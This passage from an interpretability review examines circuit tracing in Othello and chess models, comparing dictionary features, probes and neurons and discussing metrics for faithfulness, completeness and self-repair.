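In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) are more positive about dictionaries. They trained autoencoders on each layer of an eight-layer Othello model, with ten random starting points, and mapped which squares the best features could classify. These maps showed clear patterns, such as corners and edges in layer 1, while the maps for linear probes looked more scattered. They conclude that autoencoders find more distinct features.

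The comparison between the autoencoder maps and the probe maps supports few conclusions, because they measure different things. The autoencoder maps count features with an AUROC above 0.7, where AUROC is the chance that a feature is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one. The probe maps count MLP neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to the probe. Neither map shows how accurately the probe reads each square. That accuracy is reported separately, and it improves with depth.

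Du and colleagues also found features in layers 2 to 4 that seem to represent stable discs, which can never flip again. They first defined stability and then searched for features that matched it. A probe could have used the same labels, so this result doesn't show that dictionary features reveal something a probe would miss. Since every occupied corner is stable, some of these features may only detect a disc in the corner. Du and colleagues acknowledge that stability might be a mixture of simpler corner and edge features, and their results varied between random seeds.

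### Chess players rate BT4's units

The clearest evidence against using neurons comes from chess. Lin and colleagues asked three players to rate units from BT4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Consistency measures how well the activations of a unit fit together, and complexity measures how sophisticated the concept seems:

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
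| Lorsa feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players rated the units blind. To keep the comparison fair, Lin and colleagues hid the display that shows which squares a Lorsa feature draws on, so Lorsa features may be easier to interpret in practice than the ratings suggest. The difference between transcoder features and neurons is large, and it isn't due to the features representing simpler concepts.

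There were only three raters, and their skill varied widely, with one rated above 2100 and another just above 1000. The scores they gave also don't show whether a unit's description would be precise across many games. The comparison doesn't include probe directions, which would have had an advantage because they come with labels.

BT4's neurons may be less consistent than Othello-GPT's because of superposition. The 2024 team thought Othello-GPT was far too large for its task, with room to memorize many rules, so it may have separate neurons for many of them. BT4 has to represent tactics and evaluate positions, so it probably reuses neurons much more. If this is right, the good results for neurons in the large Othello-GPT may not apply to He and colleagues' small model, which has only 512 neurons per layer, or to language models.

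### Choosing a unit by depth

A circuit can use different units in different layers. Dictionary features are a good choice in the first layer of an Othello model because they often have simple, accurate labels for moves and unplayed squares. They may not be much better than neurons there, since the 2024 team also found first-layer neurons that detect individual moves.

In the middle layers, where the model represents who owns each square, probe directions are the best nodes. Each square has two, they seem to capture all the linearly readable information, and edits along them work reliably. Dictionary features or neurons are still needed to explain how the model computes the board, because a probe shows only the result of that computation.

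In the late layers of the large Othello-GPT, the evidence is strongest for neurons. Many of them detect line patterns with high accuracy, and removing them affects the expected moves. The evidence on late dictionary features conflicts. He and colleagues found features for individual legal moves, but Zhang could describe very few features accurately, possibly because the dictionary was dense and the list of questions was incomplete. In BT4, transcoder features are much easier to interpret than neurons.

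These judgements combine results from different models, and nobody has run the experiment that would compare the units directly. The small Othello-GPT from He and colleagues would suit this. A researcher could take one MLP layer and train decision trees for its neurons, for the features of a transcoder that reproduces its output, and for probe directions in its input. All the trees should have the same depth, use the same questions, and be trained on boards sampled as they occur in real games. The questions would need to include every line pattern and whether a move to each square is legal.

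The next step would be to trace the same legal moves with each kind of unit and count the units needed to explain 90% of each move's logit. The researcher could then check how many of the discs required by the rules appear in each circuit, remove the circuit's units, and measure the effect on the move. Zhang's results also make the choice of moves important. A fair test would use moves chosen at random, including those whose circuits contain features that nobody can label.

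## Testing whether a traced circuit is faithful and complete

The rules of Othello give a complete list of the reasons a move can be legal, so a researcher can calculate what fraction of those reasons a traced circuit explains, which nobody can do for a language model. Unless a source is cited, the pattern counts below are calculated from the rules.

### Counting line patterns

Suppose a square has $d$ squares beyond it in some direction. A line pattern needs at least one opposing disc and then an own disc, so the own disc can be on any square from the second to the last. This gives $d-1$ patterns in that direction, or none if $d$ is 0 or 1.

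On the 6×6 board, the corner A1 has five squares beyond it along its row, its column and one diagonal, and none in the other directions. Each of these three lines has 5 − 1 = 4 patterns, which makes 12. The table lists the opposing discs first and then the own disc:

| Opposing discs | Row | Column | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2, then A3 | B1, then C1 | B2, then C3 |
| 2 | A2–A3, then A4 | B1–C1, then D1 | B2–C3, then D4 |
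| 3 | A2–A4, then A5 | B1–D1, then E1 | B2–D4, then E5 |
| 4 | A2–A5, then A6 | B1–E1, then F1 | B2–E5, then F6 |

The published A1 circuit shows only two of the 12 patterns, the shortest row and the shortest column, but the model may well have features for the other ten.

For a whole board, it is easier to count by line. A line of $L$ squares has $(L-1)(L-2)/2$ patterns in each direction. On the 8×8 board, the rows and columns have 672 patterns and the diagonals have 364. The four centre squares are occupied from the start and can never be moves, so we have to subtract their patterns:

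| Board | All squares | Centre squares | Playable squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 1,036 | 4 × 19 = 76 | 960 |
| 6×6 | 360 | 4 × 11 = 44 | 316 |

The 2024 team's total of 1,036 patterns for the original Othello-GPT therefore includes 76 that can't make any move legal. If the team's 75.2% coverage for accurate neurons is a share of all 1,036, and none of those neurons detects patterns for centre squares, the neurons cover about 81% of the patterns that can make a move legal.

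The model has to handle all 12 patterns for A1, but it doesn't need a separate feature for each. A single feature could cover all four row patterns, for example. A run of opposing discs ends at the player's first disc, so at most one pattern can hold in each direction. Each of the three lines therefore has one of four patterns or none, which gives 5³ − 1 = 124 combinations that make A1 legal. It is therefore better to test a circuit on boards where only one particular pattern makes A1 legal than to look for 12 features.

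### What a full test would report

A full test of an A1 circuit would count how many of the 12 patterns have an A1 logit that the circuit accounts for. It would also include near misses, such as boards where A2 is theirs and A3 is mine but A1 is occupied. A circuit that predicts A1 on those boards is wrong, even if it covers all 12 patterns.

The test would measure how much of each feature's activation the listed contributors explain. Positive and negative contributions need separate totals. If a feature's contributions total +10 and −9, its net input is +1, so a single contributor of +1 would seem to explain all of it. He et al. give neither total for L2A474, their board-state feature.

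Researchers should report reconstruction errors separately for common and rare boards, because dictionaries may do worse on unusual inputs. For example, in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't find out where the refusal came from.

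Evaluations should also report accuracy on rare boards separately. Suppose a circuit fails only when A2 to A5 are all theirs and A6 is mine. If that pattern is the only reason A1 is legal on one board in 10,000, the failure will barely change an average over all boards. It may not change the accuracy of the top-ranked move at all, since a model that assigns A1 too low a probability can still rank another legal move first.

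*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this problem, using a hypothetical version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which any column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that always gives each column the same probability has no information about the board, yet its next move is valid in more than 99% of states.

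### Faithful circuits that are incomplete

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Wang et al., who studied a circuit in a language model. As *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains it, a circuit $C$ is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model $M$:

$$|F(C) - F(M)| \text{ is small}$$

Here $F$ is a score such as accuracy. Measuring $F(C)$ requires a patching experiment that removes everything outside the circuit, so researchers can use patch-free tracing to find a candidate circuit but not to show that it is faithful in this sense. Removing nearly the whole model is also more likely to produce unnatural activations than removing a single feature.

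A short Othello opening shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose the game starts, as in the first example of the rules, with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. (The standard start has these colours swapped, which gives a mirror image of the same game.) After the moves C5, C6 and D6, it is White's turn:

```
    3 4 5 6
 C  . . B W
 D  . B B B
 E  . W B .
 F  . . . .
```

White has two legal moves, C4 and E6, and each is legal along two lines. C4 is legal along its row, because of C5 and C6, and along its column, because of D4 and E4. A circuit that contained only the row pattern could still predict C4 perfectly on this board. But if we removed the row pattern from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would no longer predict C4, whereas a model that had learned the rule would still predict it from the column pattern.

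Finding such gaps requires testing many combinations of parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* notes that Wang et al.'s criteria for completeness and minimality both involve searching the space of circuits. Othello's rules make this search manageable for a single square such as A1, which has 12 patterns. If a researcher can identify the parts of the model that handle each pattern, there are only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets to remove. An exhaustive search over all 316 patterns on the 6×6 board would be impossible.

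### Completeness and replacement scores

Researchers can also measure how much of a traced graph passes through error nodes, without removing anything. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

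$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They use these influences to calculate two scores, which are defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026). The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that reaches the output from the input tokens without passing through an error node.

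Suppose a chain of three nodes ends at a logit, and each node gets 80% of its input from the previous step and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is only 0.8³ = 0.51. A path through the 6×6 relevance graph can contain at most 12 nodes, and in a chain of that length even 5% error at each step would reduce the replacement score to 0.54.

The same difference shows up in real graphs. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got these scores from two kinds of transcoder with 10 million features each:

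| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Cross-layer features usually make the paths through a graph shorter, so the paths pick up fewer errors.

Pruning a graph to make it readable also lowers its completeness. For another prompt, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. A tree as small as the published A1 circuit could therefore omit a lot even if every node in it is correct.

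These scores would be misleading for He and colleagues' dictionaries, whose near-perfect reconstruction would put both close to 1. A dictionary of arbitrary perpendicular directions and their opposites would score a perfect 1 on both. Counting line patterns would expose that dictionary, because nobody could find "A2 is theirs" among its features. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports a milder case of misleading scores in language models, where the design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the design's 452 active features per token, compared with a budget of 360 for the others.

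The scores also take attention patterns as given, so an Othello graph could score perfectly without explaining why a head attended to move 7.

The scores also can't show whether the replacement works in the same way as the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that adding the error terms back makes the replacement behave identically to the original, but only on the recorded input. To test the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the real model and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough for choosing which connections to test but not for trusting each one. When they made the same changes in the real model and the replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

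### How much computation tracing saves

He and colleagues compare three ways of finding which of $n$ upstream features contribute to one downstream feature:

| Method | Computation | Unnatural activations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | $n$ runs of the model | yes |
| Direct patching | $n$ runs of one module | yes |
| Patch-free tracing | $n$ runs of one module | no |

Causal patching removes a feature and reruns every later module, whereas direct patching reruns only the module that computes the downstream feature. By this comparison, patch-free tracing saves computation only relative to causal patching.

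The table actually understates the saving. Once the gates are fixed, an MLP is linear, so a researcher can work backwards from the downstream feature $Y$ once and reuse the result for every upstream feature $k$:

$$g = W_{\text{in}}^{\top}\big(\sigma(z) \odot W_{\text{out}}^{\top} e_Y\big), \qquad \mathrm{ADC}_k = f_k\,(g \cdot d_k)$$

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same property to compute all the edges into a node with one backward pass. In the small Othello model, running an MLP on one token takes about 131,000 multiplications. For 1,000 upstream features, direct patching takes about 131 million multiplications, while one backward step and 1,000 dot products take about 260,000, roughly 500 times fewer.

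This advantage matters for large models, but the Othello model is small enough that causal patching is practical too. A feature late in a 60-move game has about 60,000 candidate upstream features, 1,000 at each token. One run of the model on the whole game takes roughly 70 million multiplications, so causal patching of every candidate takes about 4 trillion, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds or minutes. Researchers could therefore have checked a complete trace by causal patching, but the 0.68 overlap that He and colleagues report compares their method only with direct patching. They call the method an efficient alternative to removing features and don't claim that it is much better.

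### A share of the output or the effect of removal

As the last column of the table shows, patch-free tracing uses only activations from a real game. It measures a feature's share of the recorded value, while patching measures the effect of removing the feature. The two results can differ even when neither contains an error.

Attribution patching takes little compute to estimate the effect of removing a feature. It runs the unaltered model once, calculates the gradient of the output with respect to every activation, and multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's strength. It takes about as much compute as patch-free tracing and also uses only natural activations. Unlike a frozen trace, the gradient includes the feature's effect on attention weights and gates, but the method assumes that the output would keep changing at the same rate until the feature is fully removed.

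Here is an invented example. A head attends to two earlier moves. A feature on one of them has two effects: the head copies a value of 1 from it, and it raises the attention score of its move. Without the feature, both moves have a score of 0 and the first has nothing to copy. The head copies −1 from the other move:

| | Feature raises the score by 2 | Feature raises the score by 6 |
|---|---|---|
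| Output with the feature | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Output without it | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Actual fall | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Estimate from the gradient | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Contribution with attention frozen | 0.88 | 1.00 |

When the feature raises the score by 2, the gradient is nearly right and the frozen contribution is too low. When the feature raises it by 6, the head already gives the feature's move almost all its attention. A small change in the score would then have little effect, so the gradient misses most of the feature's effect on attention.

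Gradients can also predict the results of patching much less accurately than this. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 Large, a method that freezes gates and attention predicted these results far better than ordinary gradients did, but the same may not hold for Othello features.

A researcher may instead want to know how the model would respond if D5 belonged to the other player. The most natural test is to run the model on another legal game in which the other player owns D5 and the rest of the board is as similar as possible. Freezing the trace or removing a D5 feature doesn't answer this question directly. Finding such games takes a search, because changing one move can alter many later flips, but a program can generate millions of candidates.

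### Self-repair

Self-repair also separates a feature's recorded contribution from the effect of removing it. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit for C4. A later backup is normally inactive, but adds 1.5 if the feature is missing. The three methods would give these results:

| Method | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| Patch-free tracing | 2 |
| Direct patching, straight to the logit | 2 |
| Causal patching | 0.5 |

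Patch-free tracing correctly shows that the feature supplied 2 on this board, but the model could nearly do without it, as causal patching shows. A complete circuit should include both the feature and the backup. Tracing active features would miss the backup, and causally patching one feature at a time might lead a researcher to discard the feature.

Some apparent self-repair in Othello may come from the last-layer units that suppress legal moves. These units may respond more strongly to a square with two line patterns than to a square with one. Removing one of two patterns for C4 may therefore make them suppress C4 less, restoring part of its logit. This could explain the self-repair that Nanda observed in the last MLP layer, even if the model has no dedicated backup. A researcher could check this by repeating Nanda's test on squares with one pattern and squares with two.

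Comparing inputs can reveal units that matter because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues studied "can't answer" features, which the names of known people suppress. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin and examined features that were active for either. In Othello, we could similarly compare a board where A1 is legal with a nearly identical board where it is illegal. A feature that is active only on the second board may suppress the model's prediction of A1, and we can use the rules to identify exactly which fact about the board changed.

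### What the rules don't settle

The rules determine which moves are legal, but a network can find those moves in many ways. It might track who owns each square and then check each line, or it might use thousands of shortcuts based on the order of moves. A circuit could cover all 960 patterns under either method, so it is important to know whether these networks have a coherent model of the board.

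Yuan and Søgaard think they do, and call their results considerably stronger evidence than earlier probe studies provided. All seven of the language models they trained on the full set of synthetic games chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also learned linear maps from one model's final activations to another's. For synthetic games, the mapped activations had cosine similarities of 73% to 97%.

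High similarity scores show that the models have learned something in common, but not that they have learned to represent the board. Activations from the same point in the same game could also be similar because both models represent the last move or the number of moves so far. The evidence is weaker still because the scores come from models that were trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time.

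Yuan and Søgaard also had the models predict two moves in a row, which they see as a harder test of planning, and the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Making legal moves doesn't require planning, though, because once the first move is in the list, predicting the second is the same task again. Vafa and colleagues found that the original Othello-GPT could play entire games without an illegal move, so the higher error may have more to do with how the seven models were trained or prompted than with any general limit.

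Vafa and colleagues test for a coherent model using only its predictions. Their approach relies on a theorem from the study of formal languages: two states of a system are different if and only if some sequence of later moves is legal from one and not from the other. This leads to two tests:

- Compression: if two move orders lead to the same board, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
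- Distinction: if they lead to different boards, it should allow the continuations that are legal on one board but not on the other, and only after the right move order. Precision and recall measure how well it does.

They applied the tests to two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games:

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
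|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on synthetic games is nearly perfect. But the compression test used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from openings, and the result provides little evidence about rare positions late in a game.

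The score of zero for the championship network may be too harsh. The test counts a move as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. A pair of move orders fails if any of 30 sampled continuations contains a move that is allowed after one order but not the other, so a move with a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other is enough to fail the pair. A network that imitates strong players will give many legal but bad moves a probability near or below 1%, so the test partly measures which moves the network favors.

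A second experiment avoids this problem by checking only whether the network's chosen moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues let each network play, but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of replacement per move, the championship network completed 66% of games legally, compared with 99% for the synthetic one. About 55% of 60-move games would have no replacement. If the championship network completed all of those, it completed only about a quarter of the rest. With a 10% chance of replacement, it completed 5% of games. Its knowledge of the board doesn't extend far beyond the kind of games it was trained on.

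He and colleagues' Othello model and the two 6×6 models were trained on random games, which is reassuring, but nobody has reported these tests for them. The chess language model learned from human games, so its board representation could have the same weakness as the championship network's.

Many imperfect rules can produce coherent behaviour if later layers correct their mistakes. A test based only on predictions can't distinguish this from a compact algorithm, so passing the tests doesn't show how a network computes the board. The 2024 team found its bag of heuristics in the same synthetic-game network that scored so well on these tests.

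Circuit tracing could help tell them apart. In the position shown earlier, Black could have played the two moves in the opposite order, so the game began D6, C6, C5. The board and White's legal moves would be the same. A researcher could trace the circuit for C4 after each order and compare the two circuits layer by layer. If they differ only in the early layers, the network probably works out the board first and then uses it to find legal moves. If they still differ close to the output, the network may be using the order of moves even though it reaches the same answer.
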